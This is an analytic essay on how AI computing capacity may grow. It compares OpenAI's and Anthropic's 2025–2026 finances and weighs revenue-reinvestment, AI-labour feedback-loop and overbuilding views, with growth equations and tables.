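OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which became public through the press, show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Its revenue grew by about half between the second and third quarters, to $10 billion. Its operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned that quarter. Unless revenue more than doubled in the fourth quarter, planned compute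 spending alone would exceed revenue for the year.

Annualized revenue figures need some caution. In October OpenAI put its own at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Friar's three pairs of numbers use the same kind of measure.

Anthropic started smaller and has come closer to covering its costs. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, while its operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, its revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but it had an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term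 compute*, attributes the loss mainly to rented short-term compute, which cost much more than compute under long contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.9 billion | $8.1 billion |
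| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Spending on compute, 2026 | $50 billion planned for the year | $18.8 billion from January to September |

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks because the two companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). Cloud partner sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

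Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. This loss is a poor measure of its ability to buy compute, because about $94 billion of it was an accounting charge. Investors hold notes that they can exchange for shares, and as the company's valuation rose, accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. HeadTopics' *アンソロピック11月19日にIPO 公開価格1株70〜78ドル、最大644億ドル調達へ* (2026) gives a nine-month total of $18.8 billion, so Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third, calculated from that quarter's figures. Anthropic spent 57% of its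 nine-month revenue on compute, while OpenAI's cloud bill in 2025 was more than 120% of its revenue.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to run models for customers, while at least two-thirds of its compute bill went to training, research and internal use. Its revenue of $16.3 billion was nearly seven times what it spent on running models for customers. Supporters of the revenue view can reasonably take this as a sign that running models pays for itself many times over. But a company that stopped training would soon offer worse models than its competitors, so Anthropic can't spend all of that margin on serving more customers. Most of the compute it buys with its revenue doesn't add to the number of instances that customers can use.

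### Whether revenue drives compute or investors drive both

Friar's figures show compute and revenue growing together, but not that one causes the other. Investment could be driving both. A company that raises $20 billion can rent more chips, train better models and hire more salespeople, and its revenue will rise along with its compute even if no customer's payment buys a chip. Two quantities that both triple every year will also have a constant ratio, whatever the reason for their growth.

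The timing of purchases supports the explanation that emphasises investors. Anthropic linked its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. It must therefore have placed orders between mid-2024 and mid-2025 for the compute it used in early 2026. Its revenue from the start of 2024 to mid-2025 was about $1.5 billion, while its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was nearly $9 billion. Past sales could not have justified such orders, so Anthropic and its backers were betting on future sales. Those sales had grown enough to pay the bills when they arrived.

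The two companies' results also contradict a strict reading of "directly tracks". Anthropic's compute bill in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI, yet in the third quarter of 2026 it earned more than OpenAI, even allowing for some difference in accounting. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, while its revenue was 14 times higher. Customers wanted its models for writing software, and it sold them far more per unit of compute. OpenAI's revenue may have stayed closer to its ratio of $10 billion a gigawatt. Epoch AI cites forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At that ratio, the forecast implies $50 to $60 billion for OpenAI, close to the annualized figure it gave in October.

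Anthropic's cash flow is evidence that revenue pays for compute. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $3.93 billion more from its operations than it spent on them, and it invested only $482 million in equipment (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its customers therefore covered the rent on its compute in that half-year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion, much more than it would have had left if it had relied mainly on its investors.

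But rent alone is not enough to expand capacity, because someone has to pay for the chips first. Hindustan Times describes one arrangement in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and in October 2026 Broadcom announced another for $63 billion. Lenders accept these deals because they expect Anthropic to earn enough to pay the rent. The debt therefore depends on future revenue, and it is far larger than a year's sales.

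Investors also respond to revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in late May it raised $65 billion. In November its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company also raised $26 billion privately from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, as Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports. Together the new shares brought in about three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

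A small change to the reinvestment equation covers this effect. If every dollar of revenue attracts f dollars of outside capital for compute, then

dK/dt = ((s + f)v/p − δ)K

At the assumed price of $40 billion per gigawatt, s + f must have been about 5.4 to produce OpenAI's growth in 2025. Even if OpenAI had spent all its revenue on compute, investors, cloud companies and lenders would have had to add about $4.40 to each dollar. In this version of the view, revenue may still be the ultimate cause of the expansion, but only as long as people with capital keep adding much more money to it. Friar acknowledges these other sources in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), which lists product revenue, private capital and commercial partnerships as playing different roles in supporting growth.

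Some of the outside money also goes back to the investors who supply it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by 2036. Critics call such arrangements circular deals. These deals make Jassy's observation about demand weaker evidence for the revenue view, because some customers who use up Amazon's new capacity pay for it partly with money from Amazon and other investors.

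If revenue drives compute, companies should use less compute when revenue falls, but long contracts delay that response. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in Anthropic's prospectus and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value. After further deals the total reached $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the commitments due in that year would take up all of it. OpenAI's stated approach is more cautious. Friar wrote that it commits capital in stages as it sees real demand.

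Even when revenue buys compute, it may not add to the world's supply. When customers wanted more from Anthropic than its long-term contracts could provide, it rented another $5 billion worth of compute at short notice. In the spring it had already agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The chips already existed, so these deals shifted carrying capacity from others to Anthropic.

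Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, which left most of it for them to bid on. In its illustration, two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. They would double their share in 2.5 years and hold about 80% within five. After that, their revenue could buy more compute only if it led manufacturers to build more. The strong link between revenue and compute in Friar's figures could then weaken, because it comes from years in which a growing company could take chips from the rest of the industry.

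### How much more customers will pay

The reinvestment equation assumes that every new gigawatt earns as much as the last, which can't continue indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $108 billion a year. If that sum tripled every year, it would exceed the output of the world economy in a little over six years. Their current revenue is also small next to the yearly investment in AI chips and data centres, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion in 2026, though much of that equipment serves other companies and other kinds of AI.

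Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its commitments, and raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. One slower quarter is weak evidence of saturation, because growth of 47% a quarter is still almost fivefold a year, and a shortage of compute could have held sales back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company that buys compute for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth would go bankrupt.

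Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, expects lower prices to keep demand growing. She cites the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. OpenAI tested the idea in July 2026, when it cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. Customers would have to use Luna five times as much to keep its revenue at the same level.

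How much compute that takes depends on efficiency. OpenAI had recently cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, so the same chips could handle 1.25 times as many requests. Five times the use would then need four times the compute, and each unit of compute would earn a quarter of what it did before. Earlier savings may have made up some of the difference. Still, a price cut can increase demand for instances while reducing revenue per unit of compute. Cheaper chips can offset that reduction. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective every year, and growth depends on the ratio v/p, so revenue can keep expanding capacity at the same pace if v falls no faster than p.

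A simple way to include limited demand is to let revenue per gigawatt fall as capacity grows:

v(K) = v₀/(1 + K/H)

Here v₀ is the revenue per gigawatt when compute is scarce, and H is the capacity at which it has fallen by half. Total revenue then approaches a maximum of v₀H, however much compute companies install. Let c₀ = sv₀/(pδ) be the number of gigawatts that one gigawatt can pay for over its life while compute is scarce. If c₀ is above 1, capacity that depends on revenue alone grows until it reaches

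K* = H(c₀ − 1)

and stops there. If c₀ is below 1, revenue can't sustain any capacity by itself.

Suppose customers' demand is large enough that H is 100 gigawatts. With v₀ at $10 billion, p at $40 billion and every dollar of revenue spent on compute, c₀ is 1.25 and capacity levels off at 25 gigawatts. If v₀ doubled to $20 billion, c₀ would be 2.5 and the limit would rise sixfold, to 150 gigawatts. Because c₀ is close to 1 at present prices, a modest change in what customers pay, or in what a gigawatt costs, has a large effect on the amount of compute that revenue can support.

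## The view that AI labour will build computing power itself

Turning money into computing power takes labour. Engineers design chips, technicians run chip factories and construction crews build data centres. If AI systems and robots did most of these jobs, as proponents of the AI-labour view expect, companies could add computing power without first hiring and training more people.

Much of the work on this view comes from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford that studies the effects of advanced AI. Tom Davidson, who estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run, now works there. Most of the machines in Forethought's scenarios do not exist yet, so it bases its estimates on how research and manufacturing have responded to human effort.

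### Software, chip technology and chip production

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and other software, which produces better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories can make more powerful chips. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build and run chip factories, and mine and transport the materials.

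All three loops can raise the carrying capacity, K, through less compute per instance, more compute per chip or more chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy available on Earth |

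Forethought describes its probabilities and its estimates of the room for improvement as very rough. The probabilities are estimates of the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the work in a loop. They leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the real chance is lower. The software figure covers only training efficiency, and gains there don't translate directly into more instances.

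The probabilities depend mainly on how much output rises when research effort doubles. If output more than doubles and feeds back into research effort, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Forethought's central estimate for software is 1.2 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, but its range is 0.4 to 3.6, so the chance of acceleration is only about even.

The history of chips looks more favourable. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, which is 20 doublings of output for about four of investment. But that investment also paid for laboratories and equipment, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less per doubling, as Forethought acknowledges.

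The argument for acceleration in chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and more than twice as many if robot design improves. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

Yet chip production would probably be the last of the three to be automated. AI companies can record their own researchers and train models on the records. Chip engineers work at other companies, often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, and need physical experiments to test ideas. Factory work also requires advanced robots, where AI has progressed slowly. Forethought therefore considers several paths plausible. Software improvements alone might improve AI greatly within months and then shorten the delays in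 the chip industry. They might also stall after a thousandfold gain, or never accelerate, and most progress would then come from a slow expansion of factories.

### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could take over the physical work. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Forethought presents the analysis as a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

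The process would start with AI directing human workers. They would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI systems would use the recordings to advise each worker in real time, improve how factories run and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

- Bringing average workers up to the level of the best would roughly double output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
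- Running every firm as well as the top firms would roughly triple it.
- Moving office workers whose jobs AI has taken into manual work could double it again.

Together these give a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to ten. The estimate probably counts some gains twice, since top firms are productive partly because they employ better workers. Doubling the number of workers doubles output only if the number of machines doubles too. A chip factory under construction, for example, would have to wait for ASML's equipment unless ASML and its suppliers sped up as well.

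Human workers can only become so efficient, and growth beyond that point would require robots. In the stage of autonomous robot factories, AI-directed machines would do all the physical work, including making more machines. The factories would reproduce as a network, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many early robots might be humanoid, because people designed most existing equipment for human bodies.

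Converting existing factories to make robots could speed up the start. 80,000 Hours suggests that car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. The robots could provide labour for building chip factories, but the chip factories would still need to be built.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble a wide range of structures. Forethought argues for it on the grounds that smaller organisms reproduce faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, which Forethought takes as evidence that a system of machines could eventually double in days or weeks. Bacteria and flies can't build a modern economy, though, so the comparison shows that fast reproduction is physically possible but not how engineers could achieve it with chips and machine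 tools.

### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long robots would initially take to double in number. Both assume current physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves is to compare what they produce with what they cost. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it could reproduce that capital in about two years. Forethought adjusts for labour costs, construction delays, factories that run day and night, and better management by AI, and arrives at a year or less. The estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and transport that manufacturers rely on, which would also have to grow.

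The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, and if it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But $100,000 covers only the use of existing factories. Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years to include the cost of new factories and of building them quickly, then halves it because AI would replace the human planning and design that go into a robot today.

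The main text concludes that the doubling time would be on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". The appendix notes that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Forethought also tries to estimate how fast the doubling time would shrink. It has no reliable data on how robot costs fall with experience, so it uses figures from other industries, where production had to double about one to five times to halve the cost. It therefore expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

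The estimates become less credible as Forethought extends them. If robots each used 100 watts, as a human body does, 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far. By then, the number of robots would double in a few days at the slowest learning rate. At the fastest, it would double in less than a second, which no factory could do. Forethought also warns that one kind of machine or infrastructure whose cost falls slowly could hold back all the rest.

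### The scaling exponent and finite-time divergence

All of these estimates concern how the speed of building depends on what already exists. A simple equation for this is

dK/dt = gK^φ

where φ is the scaling exponent, the power of existing capacity to which the rate of building new capacity is proportional. K can stand in for the AI workforce because the number of instances stays close to K while there is enough work for them. The equation also assumes that robots, where the work needs them, grow along with instances.

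At φ = 1, twice the capacity builds twice as fast, and K grows exponentially at the rate g. This is the reinvestment equation from the revenue view, with labour instead of money. Below 1, growth continues but slows in percentage terms, and above 1 it speeds up. For any φ other than 1, the solution is

K(t) = [K₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)gt]^(1/(1−φ))

With K₀ = 1 and g = 1 per year, small differences in φ lead to very different results:

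| φ | K after 4 years | K after 5 years | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | 32 | 45 years |
| 1 | 55 | 148 | 11.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3,125 | Infinite | 4.5 years |

The last column uses Forethought's rough estimate of how far chip production could expand with energy available on Earth.

At φ = 1.2 the first doubling takes about 0.65 years and each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. This is finite-time divergence. In general it occurs at

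t* = K₀^(1−φ)/((φ−1)g)

As in Cohen's model, divergence means that the equation stops applying before t*, because some process that it leaves out takes over. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real divergence. He points out that an equation of this kind can still describe part of a process well, much as an exponential describes the early part of a logistic curve. Adding a distant ceiling M to the equation gives

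dK/dt = gK^φ(1 − K/M)

and the population is back to an S-shaped path, with a much steeper climb.

Ord's main objection is that each round of a feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. This delay has a large effect even in the example above. Suppose that capacity built during one year can help with construction only from the next year on. At φ = 1.2, K then grows from 1 to 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and, after five years, 76. Growth is still faster than exponential, but K remains finite at every date. Ord proves that a loop with a fixed generation time can never diverge, however much each round adds. Divergence requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time.

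Delays matter most for chip production. AI could considerably shorten the four to five years it takes to build a new advanced chip factory, but Ord considers it very unlikely that any such delay could fall close to zero. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate until the generation time reaches its minimum, then continue exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off.

### What determines the exponent

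In physical production, φ depends on returns to scale, or how much output rises when inputs increase. Most economists accept that doubling workers, tools and factories roughly doubles output. Today, extra output can be used to make more tools but not, directly, more workers, and doubling the tools alone raises output by much less. According to 80,000 Hours, robots would remove that restriction because factories could make workers as well as tools. If AI and robots could make every input, and technology didn't change, φ would be 1.

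Better technology raises φ. If the growth rate doubles with every n doublings of the number of robots, then φ = 1 + 1/n, and Forethought's range of one to five doublings gives values from 2 down to 1.2. Forethought's figure for the economy as a whole is n = 3, which makes φ 1.33. With that value, the equation diverges after 4.8 years if the first doubling takes a year and after 14.5 years if it takes three, so the difference between "a year" and "a few years" in Forethought's note moves the date by about a decade.

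Inputs that AI cannot make lower φ. These might include suitable land, scarce minerals, or the approval of regulators and neighbours. In a standard production function in which the inputs AI and robots can make have weight a and fixed inputs have weight 1 − a, doubling the first group multiplies output by 2^a. Adding the gains from technology gives

φ = a + 1/n

If fixed inputs have a weight of only 20% and n is 5, φ falls from 1.2 to 1 and the divergence disappears. The result is worse for the AI-labour view if an input has no substitute, because capacity then grows only as fast as the scarcest input, as in the outside-supply view.

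For software, economists usually start from a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = kL^λA^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of algorithms, L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The number λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, because doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. The exponent is therefore 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β.

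The ratio λ/β is the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of research effort produces. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing past growth in algorithms and research inputs, and Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this method. Forethought's central estimate of the ratio is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If λ were, say, 0.6, the central estimate would give φ = 1.1 and the ends of the range would give 0.1 and 1.4. A range this wide leaves open whether the software loop would accelerate, or even keep up with exponential growth.

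Several feedback loops may together produce accelerating growth even if each is too weak to do so alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors, where progress in one makes the others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to divergence within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and it assumes fully automated software research from the start, which no company has yet achieved. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four economists say that explosive growth requires increasing returns, meaning that each dollar spent on running AI models eventually brings back more than a dollar of output.

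### The human population as a precedent

Supporters of this view often point out that the human population grew faster than exponentially for most of history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve in *Science*, fitted to population estimates covering about 2,000 years, that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation similar to the Condorcet–Cohen model, in which more people produced more ideas, and the resulting technology could support a larger population. As Ord recounts, Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, which corresponds to φ = 2.

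The pattern ended soon after von Foerster published his curve. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, but the actual number was 7.8 billion. In a paper that first appeared in 2000, after the growth rate had been falling for three decades, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette moved the date of the divergence to around 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a change to a new pattern of growth.

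Human population growth slowed because families had fewer children as they became richer, not because the world ran out of food or land. Extra output therefore stopped turning into extra people. 80,000 Hours argues that AI would restore this link, since owners can spend extra output directly on more chips and robots. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible, but the human case also shows that a model can fit centuries of data well and still be a poor guide to when the feedback behind it will weaken. Owners could also choose to spend the output on something else.

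### Evidence from AI research in 2026

The available evidence is strongest for software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes its staff moving from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements from several companies. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about how to proceed with research, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

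OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so the increase is so large partly because OpenAI had used so little before. It still shows that the company considered AI labour worth a large amount of compute that it could have used for experiments.

Writing more code does not necessarily mean making more progress, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Estimates from technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On set problems, models usually beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often failed at complex debugging.

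Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, work out how large these gains must be for AI progress to speed up without any growth in human labour or compute. They measure capabilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score. They assume that research effort and efficiency rise in proportion, because both roughly tripled every year in the past. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must in turn triple research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point.

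The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI had quadrupled productivity over that period, as the Anthropic engineers believed, the gain would be 9% per point. With METR's lower survey figures, it would be 2 to 4% per point. Self-sustaining acceleration would have required productivity to rise nearly twelvefold over the same period. The authors conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration".

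The authors acknowledge that their conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one estimate they list, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the engineers' 9% would be enough. But METR's figures would still fall short, and the jump in OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, which raises the threshold. The authors also expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

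Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out divergence, because divergence depends on how returns behave at every later level, and a loop may strengthen or weaken after it is measured. Knowing the generation time would also help, and Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report it.

### Evidence from chips, robots and construction

Cunningham and colleagues' 9% figure covers only software, so it does not show whether AI can build chips or data centres. They leave the economic loops for later work, partly because they expect these to be slower.

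AI has already helped with chip design and the running of data centres, but on a small scale. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified a circuit in one of Google's forthcoming AI chips. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling method that recovered an average of 0.7% of the compute in Google's data centres. This is capacity feedback, since AI labour made room for more AI instances. But the world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and at that pace it grows 0.7% in about two days.

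Robots are much further from building the computing power that AI runs on. Manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought published its note in 2025. The world's robot stock most recently doubled in six years, which is growth of about 12% a year. The fast expansion of AI compute so far has therefore come overwhelmingly from people building with conventional machines. Its speed is not evidence that φ is above 1 for AI labour, because the AI workers whose number the equation tracks have done little of the work.

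A fair test of the AI-labour view would measure whether chip factories and data centres need fewer hours of human work as AI takes over tasks, whether they are built faster, and whether robots are helping to make more robots. The data that AI companies publish on code and research decisions measure none of these.

### Bottlenecks, economists and local opposition

Many sceptics accept the mathematics but doubt that AI can replace all the necessary inputs. AI research needs experiments, and experiments need compute, so a million additional AI researchers may end up waiting for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have brought much larger gains to models that train on more compute. If this continues, a fixed stock of chips would eventually limit what AI researchers can achieve through better software. Some researchers also think most progress in algorithms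 has really come from better data, which AI might not be able to produce at the necessary quality.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Forethought adds that companies will automate the steps with the shortest delays first, then use the resulting AI to shorten the others. This is plausible for design and planning, but less so for physical steps such as installing equipment in a chip factory, where the AI may know what to do and still need robots that nobody has made yet.

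Another doubt is whether fast progress in some abilities will extend to others. AI has progressed fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Running a construction site or finding out why a production line has failed gives slower and less certain feedback. Cunningham and colleagues show that an acceleration in narrow, easily checked abilities need not lead to one in the broader abilities that the economy uses. They note that progress could still spread to these, for example if an AI system that optimises algorithms finds a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

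Most economists remain sceptical of explosive growth, and financial markets do not appear to have priced it in. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. 80,000 Hours replies that most economists treat AI as a tool that helps workers, and that models in which robots replace workers almost always produce explosive growth. It cites a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots that cost less than $10,000 lead to economic growth of 30% a year. This reply makes the disagreement about robotics rather than growth theory. Neither evidence about present firms nor a model that assumes such robots can show whether they will exist.

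Ord accepts that AI could speed up AI research and warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous. But in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects faster change. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Such a system would automate AI software development, but chip factories would still depend on people.

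Local opposition can also stop companies from building. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancelled projects over three years total $85 billion, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Robots could reduce a data centre's cost and construction time, but companies would still need a site and a permit. In the formula for φ, permission is an input that AI cannot make, and its weight may grow as sites become larger.

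## The view that computing power will be overbuilt and then fall back

Companies pay for data centres years before customers use them, increasingly with borrowed money. In the overbuilding view, some of this compute will arrive after demand has stopped growing as fast as planners expected. Capacity would then overshoot the level that customers' payments can sustain. Owners would stop buying chips, their existing chips would age, and the carrying capacity, K, would fall.

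### Who expects a glut, and who doesn't

MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, accepts that data centres are scarce today but thinks the shortage is temporary. He expects companies to overbuild, as they did with earlier internet facilities, and then expects prices and supply to fall until supply matches demand again. He also expects the fall to hurt the wider economy, and thinks American policymakers have no good way to prevent it because investors are free to put their money where they expect the highest return.

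The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, reaches a similar conclusion from the financial side. In *Data Center Moratoria Have A Lot To Recommend Them*, he argues that actual and planned spending is far ahead of any plausible revenue, and that a crash could do considerably more damage than the dot-com crash. He supports pausing new data centres for perhaps six months, partly because slower expansion would give earnings time to catch up.

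Amazon's Andy Jassy disagrees. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that in October 2026 Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, said Amazon could fund its plan, and predicted that its cloud business would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The investment strategist Grace Peters (2026) makes a more detailed case in *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر*, pointing out that the large cloud companies' order backlog rose by more than 140% in a year while their spending growth began to slow. J.P. Morgan Private Bank expects these companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, to reach its lowest point in 2027 and turn positive in 2028.

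Orders are weaker evidence than sales, because a customer that runs out of money may not honour them. Peters herself warns that sentiment could turn quickly if businesses and consumers are slow to adopt AI.

### A limit that depends on an earlier population

The delay between ordering compute and receiving it can be added to the logistic equation. Vyacheslav Yukalov, Elizaveta Yukalova and Didier Sornette did this in *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity*. Their model is

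dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K(t)), with K(t) = A + cN(t − τ)

where A is the capacity that doesn't depend on the population, c is again the feedback strength and τ is the delay. The population's path depends on c, on τ and, in some cases, on the starting point.

| Feedback strength | Delay | What the population does |
|---|---|---|
| c of 1 or more | Any | Grows without limit |
| c from 0 to 1 | Any | Settles at A/(1 − c) |
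| c from −1 to 0 | Any | Settles at A/(1 − c) after swinging above and below it |
| c below −1 | Shorter than τ₀ | Oscillates, then settles at A/(1 − c) |
| c below −1 | Exactly τ₀ | Oscillates forever |
| c below −1 | Longer than τ₀ | Swings more and more widely, then collapses to zero |

The table assumes that K is positive at the start. The critical delay is

τ₀ = arccos(1/c) / (r√(c² − 1))

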